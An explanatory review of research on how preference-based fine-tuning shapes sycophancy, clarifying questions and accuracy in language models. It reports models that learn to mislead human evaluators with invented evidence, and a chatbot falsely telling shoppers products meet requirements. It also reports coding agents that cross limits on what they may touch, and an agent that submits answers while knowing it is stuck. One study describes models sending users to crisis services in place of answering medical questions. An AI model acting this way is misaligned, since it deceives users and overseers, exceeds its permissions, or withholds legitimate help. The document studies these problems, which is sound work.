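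Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour vague replies, while Fein and colleagues found that they penalise hedged ones. These findings are compatible because a reply can be vague without admitting doubt. For example, "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" sounds confident but gives the reader almost nothing to check. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements escape penalties because they are harder to prove false. If both results hold for the same reward model, the reply least likely to be penalised is one that sounds confident and says little, like the reply about Anna that explained how to reschedule a call but didn't reschedule one. This is an inference, because the two studies tested different reward models, though several came from the same developer.

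Correcting one bias in a reward model can create the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues gave reward models school mathematics problems with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded correct one of about 477. An older reward model favoured the padded answer. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards long answers, more often picked the short wrong answer over the padded correct one. Padding wastes the reader's time, but a wrong answer is worse for someone trying to solve a mathematics problem.

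### How training enlarges a small preference

None of these preferences has to be strong to change a model's behaviour. A 60% majority for the guess about Anna makes a reward gap of only $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it leads to the odds of 58 to 1 calculated earlier, even though the cost rule favours the question. Smaller majorities are enough when $\beta$ is smaller. The table shows how often the tuned model guesses if it started out guessing and asking equally often:

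| Raters who prefer the guess | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |

With $\beta$ at 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. At 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, a 52% majority has the same effect as a 60% majority at 0.1. The result also depends on the reference model. If it asked nine times in ten, the tuned model would guess 87% of the time in the 60% case, because the original odds of 1 to 9 for guessing partly offset the 58 to 1.

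The 60% figure is invented, but measured preferences for agreement aren't far from it. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 59% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 52% in Community Alignment. Those replies also differed in other ways. Holding other features equal, Sharma and colleagues estimated that a single feature changes the preference by at most 6 percentage points. A 56% preference would still become odds of about 11 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$.

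These calculations explain how a harm that raters don't see can grow during training. It grows when avoiding it requires something that raters do see. Asking which Anna the user means saves 7.5 minutes on average, but raters see only the half minute it takes to ask. Training therefore moves the model away from asking, and the hidden harm rises with the reward. Omitting a harm from the reward doesn't increase it by itself. If raters can't tell a right guess from a wrong one, both get the same reward, and the formula leaves their relative odds unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined this problem of rewards with missing attributes in 2020.

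Over-optimisation occurs when optimising an imperfect reward further makes the real result worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and Laidlaw and colleagues later found another example, a drop in true score without a KL penalty. A well-chosen penalty turned that drop into a gain, so whether optimisation is harmful depends on whether the reward still tracks the user's interest among the replies that training makes common.

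Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised against the Claude 2 reward model. They first used a method that involves no training, generating up to 32 replies and keeping the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. The improvement was larger when the same reward model scored replies after a prompt asking for truthful ones, which suggests that it could identify truthful replies better than its ordinary scores reflected.

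In one experiment, a model instructed to be sycophantic generated 4,096 replies to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the reply that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for the reply chosen by an ideal judge that always prefers the truth. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model ranked a false reply above a truthful one.

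Two kinds of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2: giving warmer feedback on work the user liked and repeating the user's mistakes. The 58-to-1 calculation is for two replies that differ in one respect, but a real reward model scores many features at once, and some of them, such as truthfulness, count against agreeing with the user. This may be why sycophancy rose on some measures and fell on others.

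Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similarly modest effect with an automated judge. They searched for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic replies, then trained a small language model on the judge's scores for 1,000 steps. Instructions that emphasised these values produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than instructions that played them down. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate of inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

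Human ratings can't be the only source of the sycophancy in Claude 2, because the model already showed some before reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues think that learning to predict text and imitating example replies probably contributed. They also point out that training with a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, but the sycophancy remained.

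## Do models stop asking questions when only the answer is rewarded?

Herlihy and colleagues suspected that tuning on single replies had made GPT-4 favour direct answers, but they varied only its instructions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) varied the training and tracked the effect on a model's questions.

### Replaying conversations between people

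The study used written conversations in which one person had the role of an expert supporting someone in distress, teaching English, or persuading someone to donate to charity. At each of the expert's turns, a language model received the conversation so far and wrote its own version of the next message, so the model and the person responded to the same words. GPT-4 then picked out the messages that help people understand each other: clarifying questions, follow-up questions, and plain acknowledgements such as "I see".

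In one lesson, a student writes about being the leader of the class, something like a president or mayor. The teacher asks whether the student means head girl, while GPT-3.5 remarks that leading a class is a big responsibility. GPT-3.5 was on average 77.5% less likely than the human experts to write the three kinds of message. In the emotional-support conversations, it never asked a clarifying question, while the human supporters did so in 3% of their messages.

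A model could also ask often but at the wrong moments. To check this, Shaikh and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how closely the model's questions matched the places where a person had asked one. Kappa is 0 when two parties agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. People are only a rough standard, since two counsellors who independently continued the same conversations reached kappas of about 0.3 to 0.5. No one measured whether the person in distress received better support.

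To find out which stage of training matters, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on example conversations and then applied DPO with UltraFeedback, a dataset of machine-generated preferences. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage and replayed the emotional-support conversations with each version. Fine-tuning on examples had no measurable effect on kappa. During DPO, kappa fell as training continued, with an average correlation of −0.79 across the three kinds of message (−1 would be a perfectly straight decline).

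The frequencies tell a different story:

| Emotional-support messages | Clarifying: share | Clarifying: kappa | Acknowledging: share | Acknowledging: kappa | Follow-up: share | Follow-up: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral after examples | 0.47% | 0.12 | 12.1% | 0.27 | 20.0% | 0.18 |
| Mistral after DPO | 0.93% | 0.10 | 19.1% | 0.19 | 16.0% | 0.15 |
| People | 3.05% | 0.48 | 12.9% | 0.30 | 27.9% | 0.36 |

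After DPO, the model wrote clarifying questions about twice as often and acknowledgements 58% more often, while follow-up questions became rarer. Both clarification rates are below 1% and their margins of error overlap, so the doubling may be chance, but these numbers don't support the claim that preference tuning made this model clarify less often. The claim about placement is better supported, because kappa fell for all three kinds of message. However, the ten versions came from one training run, and DPO started from the version with the highest kappa, so some decline was likely anyway.

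Results for Llama 7B, which other researchers had tuned on human preferences, fit this reading. The kappa for clarifying questions fell from 0.14 in the model fine-tuned only on examples to 0.05 after DPO and 0.07 after PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The share of messages with a clarifying question hardly changed, going from 2.2% to 2.1% after DPO and 2.6% after PPO.

Models may stop asking questions because the preference data favour replies without them. In UltraFeedback, 18.35% of the rejected replies contained a question, but only 13.77% of the preferred ones did. Those figures would include closing offers such as "Would you like an example?", so they measure a dislike of questions in general. The comparisons, like other judgements of single replies, also can't show which questions would have been worth asking.

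Instructions also failed to make GPT-3.5 ask questions when people would. When the researchers told it to clarify, follow up and acknowledge, its follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42% of messages, well above the human rate of 28%. But its agreement with people about when to clarify was slightly worse than chance.

### Rewarding success on vague tasks

A model is more likely to ask a question if the reward comes after the user has answered it. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. In their main task, an agent reads a report of a software fault, searches the code and names the functions that need to change. A program compares this list with the correct one and scores it from 0 to 100, deducting points for missing or unnecessary functions. The score doesn't reflect anyone's preferences, so the experiment is only indirect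 evidence about preference-based fine-tuning, but it does show what happens when a reward measures errors and not the user's effort.

The original fault reports averaged 194 words. A language model shortened them to about 11, keeping at most one key detail. A user simulator (a language model playing the user) had the full report and answered the agent's questions. Agents that couldn't ask questions scored 64.50 on the full reports and 44.11 on the shortened ones. Letting an untrained agent ask questions didn't improve its score, because it asked poorly.

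The simulator also judged how much effort each question would take the user to answer. A question was low-effort if the full report contained the answer. It was medium-effort if the report didn't and the user replied, after some thought, that she didn't know. A high-effort question would have required her to do further work, such as inspecting the code. The proactivity score is the share of sessions with no medium- or high-effort questions.

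A session also counts as high-effort if the agent gave a wrong answer to a vague request without asking anything. This is reasonable as a measure of the total burden on the user, who has to find and repair the error. But the score then mixes friction with errors, and an agent can raise it either by asking better questions or by guessing correctly more often.

Another score measured whether agents followed the user's preferences about questions. Each simulated user had one of 20 preferences, such as accepting only multiple-choice questions, wanting one question at a time, or wanting none. Some were artificial, such as requiring a joke in every question. Sun and colleagues averaged this score only over sessions in which the agent asked something, so an agent got no credit for asking nothing when the user wanted no questions.

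They trained an open model with 36 billion parameters under several rewards and tested each version on vague requests. They also ran a second task, in which the agent answers hard factual questions by searching a collection of web pages:

| Reward in training | Software: success | Software: proactivity | Software: preferences | Web: success | Web: proactivity | Web: preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
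| None (starting model) | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 | 18.20 | 37.60 | 64.76 |
| Success only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 | 25.45 | 39.60 | 48.21 |
| Success and preferences | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 | 23.00 | 44.79 | 77.18 |
| Success and effort | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 | 26.60 | 47.42 | 55.48 |
| All three | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 | 26.63 | 47.69 | 76.85 |

Training on success alone made the agent much better at the software task and worse at following preferences. Its proactivity score fell by only 1.25 points on the software task and rose by 2 on web research. But a more successful agent gives fewer wrong answers, which by itself should have raised its proactivity score. Since the score fell on the software task, the agent's questions there probably got worse.

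When the reward ignored the user's effort, the agents kept asking questions, and asked too many. In preliminary runs without any bonus or penalty for questions, the agent averaged 4.65 questions, of which only about half were good. In a longer run with rewards for success and preferences but not for effort, medium- and high-effort questions, which ask for things the user can't easily supply, became more common as training went on.

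The ask-or-answer rule predicts this when questions cost nothing, whereas judgements of single replies probably discourage asking.

### Putting a price on questions

The full reward is the sum of three parts. Success is worth up to 1 point. The agent gains 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort. It loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. It gains another 0.05 for respecting the user's preference and loses up to 1 point for some violations, such as questioning a user who wants no questions.

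These numbers set the trade-off between friction and errors. A question that sends the user off to inspect code is worth asking only if it raises expected success by more than half the full scale. However, the training formula raises negative totals to 0, so an agent that fails completely scores 0 whether it asked one high-effort question or five.

Training on all three parts gave a success score of 56.26 on the software task, within about half a point of training on success alone, and raised proactivity to 75.55 and preference-following to 89.26. GPT-5 had a similar success score (55.83) but a proactivity score of only 36.60. Reducing the burden of questions therefore barely changed accuracy on this task. Proactivity improved less on web research, from 37.60 to 47.69.

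Each part of the reward was needed. Without the effort term, the agent followed preferences even better, but its proactivity fell below the starting model's. The agent scored highest on proactivity without the preference term, but it increasingly ignored users' preferences. For one simulated user who required questions in a particular computer format, compliance fell from nearly 100% to about 30%.

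Adding the bonus for good questions to the penalties raised the agent's average from 0.81 questions to 1.10, and the share of good questions from 90% to 93%. Penalties alone discourage asking, and the small bonus partly offsets this. The agent trained on all three rewards asked at least one question on every vague software request, up from half before training. It still asked few questions when the request was precise.

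The improvement was less secure in two further tests. When agents had to repair the fault instead of just locating it, training raised success on vague reports from 29% to about 36%, but lowered it on precise reports from 55.8% to about 53%, a drop of about three tasks out of 100. When other language models played the user, success changed little, but the proactivity score ranged from 74.85 to 89.45, so it is a loose estimate of human effort.

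*Asking What Matters* (2026) pursued a similar idea with a small model that only writes clarifying questions for a coding agent. The model's reward has four equally weighted parts: the question shouldn't repeat what the request already contains, shouldn't be generic, should be one the user can answer, and should concern information that affects success. With this model writing the questions, the agent solved as many underspecified software tasks as it did with GPT-5 writing them, while asking 41% fewer questions. The users were again simulated.

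### What programmers thought of it

Sun and colleagues also recruited 33 people with programming experience, who worked through 300 sessions with three anonymous agents: the trained one, the model it started from, and GPT-5. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, while the other two did so in 35%. Participants thought the trained agent asked about the right number of questions in 79% of cases, and often complained that the others asked too few. Its average overall rating was 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the starting model and 3.79 for GPT-5.

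The trained agent solved 71% of the problems and its starting model solved 70%, so the trained agent's better rating must have come mostly from how it interacted. GPT-5 solved 85% but received almost the same rating as the trained agent. This is a problem for anyone planning to tune on such ratings, because they barely reflected a 14-point difference in solved problems.

The study probably understates the effort of answering questions. Unlike ordinary users, participants could see the full description of the fault and the correct repair while they answered. Even so, the agent asked more high-effort questions than the other two. Some participants complained of generic or excessive questions, and of an agent that kept repeating itself when they couldn't provide a detail.

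### Whether current agents ask

Several benchmarks from 2026 remove information from a task and record whether an agent asks for it. Their results differ considerably, partly because a missing detail can be essential, guessable or impossible to notice.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from 285 variants of office, coding and tool-use tasks and gave agents a simulated user they could question. The share of trials in which an agent asked a question ranged from 0% for Gemini 3 Flash on code repair to 97% for GPT-5.2 on tool use. GPT-5.2 asked in at least 81% of trials on every kind of task, and an automated judge found needless questions in 38% of the trials where the model asked any.

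Frequent questions improved results on some tasks. On code repair, the share of tasks that GPT-5.2 solved at least once in three attempts rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of trials, and its 79% rate did not improve. Agents could reliably infer the missing detail in 35 of the 100 code-repair variants, so Sonnet didn't always need to ask. But GPT-5.2's gain suggests that some questions Sonnet didn't ask would have helped.

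Pu and colleagues then told Sonnet how much the user's time was worth. When the user was ready to answer, it asked 266 questions over 300 tool-use trials, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points compared with not being able to ask. When the user was a busy executive, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions added 8.9 points, less than half the gain per question of the 124. The agent seems to have dropped mainly its less useful questions, which suggests it had some ability to tell them apart.

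In *LHAW* the gap is in the request itself, but a harder case is when an agent discovers the gap halfway through the work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps into each of 300 database and software tasks. For example, an agent might learn from the database that seven columns could represent a school's "overall" rating, with nothing to show which one the user means. They rejected gaps that an agent could fill by searching or by a lucky guess. The ask-or-answer rule therefore clearly favors asking, since a guess is almost certainly wrong.

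With all the information, four models from early 2026 solved 86 to 91% of the database tasks at least once in three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, they solved 5 to 39%. On software tasks, the rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. Solving a task required closing every gap in the information, so the rates fell more steeply than they would in ordinary work. For example, an agent that closes each gap 60% of the time, independently of the others, would close every gap in a task with four gaps in 13% of its attempts.

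On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex's covered 14%. A little over half of each model's questions addressed a gap. On software tasks, no model found more than 37% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures. The GPT models mostly acted on a wrong belief without noticing a problem. Claude often noticed, and in 45% of the failures where it had departed from what the user wanted, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Teaching such a model to recognise doubt wouldn't be enough, because it also has to act on that doubt.

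Trinh and colleagues attribute these patterns to training, but they compared finished models, so they can't tell which part of training was responsible. They did show that training can change the behaviour. When a 32-billion-parameter model earned 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, it learned to ask more precise questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks.

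The stakes seem to have less influence than they should on whether a model asks before acting. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents that administer computer systems, where one command can delete a production database. The tests kept the system and the correct action fixed and varied how clearly the instruction stated the intention, the target and the possible extent of the effects. The agent crossed at least one limit on what it was supposed to touch in 55.8 to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination of agent and model. Signs that an action could have wide effects barely made the agents more reluctant to act, although under the ask-or-answer rule they should have.

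The latest of these tests, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests that how often an agent asks questions depends only partly on the model. It paired five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 versions, with four harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. Across six kinds of incomplete instruction, agents asked questions in 8.5 to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. Question rates varied more between harnesses than between models. A low rate in a finished product is therefore weak evidence about how its developer tuned the model.

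Agents received no answers to their questions in this benchmark, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking. They assigned each run in which the agent asked a question the average result of runs with complete instructions. When the goal was missing, this raised success from 12.5% to an estimated 36.6%. When a restriction was missing, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks but broke the restriction in every task they completed. Questions would have raised success only from 0 to 3.2%, which implies that agents asked in roughly one run in twenty. Some of these failures are understandable, because an agent has little reason to ask about a rule that no one has mentioned.

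Asking more often isn't automatically better either. In *CLEAT* (2026), methods that asked about equally often on vague instructions differed substantially in how well they judged when a question was needed. An agent may also ask for something it could look up. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated shop customer who wants boots in another size and gives her name and postcode. One agent asked sixteen times for her e-mail address and order number, which she couldn't supply, and never changed the order. After training, the same model used her name and postcode to find her account, then found the order and the right boots. Training more than doubled the share of shop tasks the agent completed, and the agent asked fewer questions.

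That training also used DPO. From one point in a search, the researchers tried eight different queries, continued the search from each to the end, and mostly preferred the query that led to the necessary evidence sooner. Unlike UltraFeedback's comparisons, these preferences were based on the results of each query. Human judgement would have been a poor substitute, because two people who compared pairs of queries agreed on the better one only 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

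## Do models trained to please make more errors?

Researchers have measured how preference-based fine-tuning affects accuracy. Their experiments bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that approval rises while accuracy doesn't, that accuracy falls, and that people get worse at spotting errors.

Let $c$ be the share of a model's answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that people approve, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they approve. Total approval is then

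$$A = c\,t + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose half the answers are correct, and people approve 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is then 55%. It rises to 65% if people start approving 60% of the wrong answers, or if they start approving 90% of the correct ones, perhaps because the model now explains them better. So a rise in approval without a rise in accuracy is bad if people are approving more wrong answers, but not necessarily if they are approving more correct ones.

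### Approval of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured these quantities with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a reading task, one model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers. In a programming task, another model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters each.

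Wen and colleagues tuned one version of the reading model with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They intended this to imitate their evaluators, who in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

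Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it. Correct judgements earned more money, and the evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. Accuracy barely changed, but the evaluators' verdicts did:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
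|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions the model got wrong both before and after tuning. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance.

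These figures can also be used to estimate how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Evaluators err by rejecting correct outputs or approving wrong ones, so their error rate is $E = c(1-t) + (1-c)f$. Adding $A$ and $E$ cancels the terms with $t$ and leaves $c + 2(1-c)f$. If accuracy stays constant, half the combined rise in $A$ and $E$ is the rise in wrong outputs that were approved. That rise is about 14.4 points for programming, nearly the whole increase in approval, and 8.4 of the 9.4 points for the Chatbot Arena reward. For the task-specific reward it is 10.8 points, more than the total increase, so those evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers.

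The evaluators kept up their effort with the tuned models, using the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both versions and spending slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540). But the tuned reading-comprehension model produced more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more plausible made-up evidence, including statistics. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, which pushed evaluators to rely on their own tests. In one case its program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untuned model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and the evaluator could easily find its mistake.

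As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correctness itself. Accuracy rose, and the evaluators' approval of wrong outputs increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### Bugs in the reading experiment

Other researchers later reviewed the code and reported major bugs. During training, the code cut each story off after 482 tokens (word fragments), although the average story has about 5,000. The reviewers estimate that the model therefore couldn't work out the answer to the vast majority of questions. The reward models didn't receive the story at all. The reviewers also found that the published starting model chose answer B 88.5% of the time, and that the models they trained with the original code gave the same letter in about 98% of their answers.

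If a model hasn't received the relevant part of the story, training can't make it more accurate, whatever the reward, and can only make it better at defending a guess. A reward model without the story also can't penalise an invented quotation. The flat accuracy in the reading task is therefore weak evidence about the effects of ordinary preference-based fine-tuning.

The reviewers reran the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena type of reward. They used a model that could handle longer texts, let it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose substantially along with the reward. When they removed the full stories but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing text accounts for much of the low accuracy, but the original pattern must also have depended on the older model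 or on the lack of written reasoning.

The rerun covered one of the three set-ups and involved no human evaluators. The reviewers found that the code for the programming task cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and they suspected that a limit on program length caused further problems. They did not run a corrected version, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect in that task.

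The original researchers replied that truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They stood by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but now described the set-up as a "model organism", a model built to exhibit a problem so that others can study it.

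Their defence is more convincing for the reward model than for the model in training. Many raters do lack the facts, like the rater who can't see which Anna the user meant, but an assistant answering questions about a document usually has the document. People did approve more wrong answers from these particular models, but the reading task no longer supports the claim that standard tuning produces this effect. The programming task is somewhat better evidence because most of its problems were intact, but its reward came from two automatic tests rather than human preferences.

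### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a case where the model has information that the user lacks. A shopping chatbot is given a table with the prices and features of three products. The user has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, but can't see the features and must ask the chatbot about them. She then buys one of the products or nothing, and rates the service from 1 to 5.

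A separate score measures the actual benefit. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the user paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $500 scores 0.5.

Liang and colleagues tuned small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons per task. A larger language model played the user and judged the conversations. When it judged them as soon as they ended, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to the user fell, eventually below zero. In one example, the tuned model told the user that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Satisfaction and benefit also diverged when the models recommended restaurants or advised on courses.

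They explain this by looking at what an immediate rating depends on. Let $s$ be the true state of affairs, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and $U(s)$ the user's benefit from her decision. In simplified notation, the two ways of valuing a conversation are

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

where $b$ is what the user believes after the conversation and $P$ is a prediction made without using the chatbot's claims. A false claim can change $b$ but not $P$. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the user and an unsuitable one −1, and the chatbot's false claim makes her 90% sure that the television is suitable. She then values the purchase at $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, while its actual value is −1. The honest reply, that no television fits, leads her to buy nothing and is worth 0. Immediate ratings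 reward the false claim and hindsight rewards the honest reply.

Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), changes the moment of judgement:

1. The user, real or simulated, talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, for instance by revealing whether the purchase meets the requirement.
3. The evaluator compares two conversations after seeing how each turned out.
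4. PPO or DPO tunes the chatbot on these comparisons in the usual way.

The simulated outcomes can contain some errors, but as long as those errors don't depend on what the chatbot said, the chatbot can't raise its reward by misleading anyone about the outcomes. With this change, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

Liang and colleagues then tested two tuned models on 200 people, who each had an assigned requirement and received replies that the models had generated beforehand. Participants gave one rating straight after deciding and another after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement:

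| Training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgements in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

On average, participants who used the model trained on immediate judgements would have done better to buy nothing. Their first ratings did not reflect this, since the ratings for the two models differed by only 0.05 points. For the model trained on immediate judgements, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a participant's first rating and the actual benefit.

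This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss serious errors. The evidence that tuning caused a decline is weaker, because people didn't test the untuned model and the decline from that starting point was measured with simulated users. The set-up also rewards deception unusually strongly, because the chatbot controls everything the user learns about the products and she rates it before she can check any of it. On a general benchmark of questions designed to detect invented information, average accuracy fell only slightly, from 44% for the untuned model to 43% after training on immediate judgements. It was 50% after training on judgements made in hindsight.

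The shopping case is also a trade between friction and errors, because the false answer ends the user's search, while she has to keep looking after the correct one, "None of these has 8K."

### Does warmth cause errors?

A friendly model might avoid giving unwelcome corrections. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier style makes models less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. This supervised fine-tuning used no ratings or reward model, so the study tests the effect of a style that people may prefer, not the effect of preference-based fine-tuning itself.

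The original models got 4 to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The abstract speaks of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and the harder versions of the questions.)

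Those harder versions added a personal remark to the question. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), included this control for only two models. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the test conditions. The warm models' replies were also shorter, but controlling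 for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Warm and original models scored about the same on tests of mathematics and, except for Llama-8B, general knowledge.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They argue that the preprint lacked a neutral control, a model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They rebuilt the dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three of the benchmarks that Ibrahim and colleagues had also used:

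| Model | Misconceptions: neutral | Misconceptions: warm | Trivia: neutral | Trivia: warm | Medicine: neutral | Medicine: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −9 | −9 | −2 | −6 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −9 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | −3 | −2 | −14 | −5 | −10 | −9 |

On average, accuracy fell by 6.3 points after neutral training and 5.9 after warm training. Shi and colleagues attribute the drops to the mismatch between rambling multi-turn conversations and short factual questions. Because accuracy also fell in their neutral control, a drop after warm training isn't enough to show that warmth caused it. But the averages depend heavily on DeepSeek. For Llama and Qwen alone, accuracy fell by 5.0 points after neutral training and 6.2 after warm training.

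Both studies may be right about the models they tested. Shi and colleagues trained only models of about 8 billion parameters, which may lose more from any fine-tuning. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, too, only the smallest model did worse on general knowledge. The cold versions of much larger models didn't get generally worse, which is hard to explain if the conversations themselves cause the damage. But cold rewriting may have improved the training data, for example by making the answers more direct. Training a large model on the original replies, which neither study did, would help settle the dispute.

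Shi and colleagues' further results don't entirely rule out warmth as a cause of errors either. They built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, and again trained models to answer warmly. This time, accuracy on misconceptions, trivia and medicine changed by 3 points at most. Another version of the dataset used the same prompts, but its answers were direct for mathematics, firm where the user was mistaken, and warm only for emotional support. The two versions therefore differ mainly in tone. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, all three models scored lower when trained on the warm version, by 15 points for Llama, 29 for Qwen and 7 for DeepSeek. The test has only 125 questions, so the 7-point gap could be chance, but the 29-point gap is large.

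Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward centred on empathy, which is closer to preference-based fine-tuning. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse and it became slightly more sycophantic. This was a single run on one 7-billion-parameter model, and they call it preliminary.

The studies also disagree about emotional users. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, models were better at resisting pressure to be dishonest, but their accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of six cases. The original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes sent users to crisis-support services instead of answering the medical question. Those referrals avoid wrong answers, but they fail users who needed an answer and have to look for it elsewhere.

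### Confidence after tuning

Errors do more harm when a model sounds certain. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. An overconfident model guesses when it should ask. Preference-based fine-tuning could plausibly make models overconfident, since the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt.

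Direct evidence for that argument is limited. In a Stanford student project, *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Breuch and Ferreira (2025) trained a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on example replies, then used DPO with UltraFeedback. During DPO, the model's calibration score fell from 0.64 to 0.16 and its accuracy score fell from 0.78 to 0.56.

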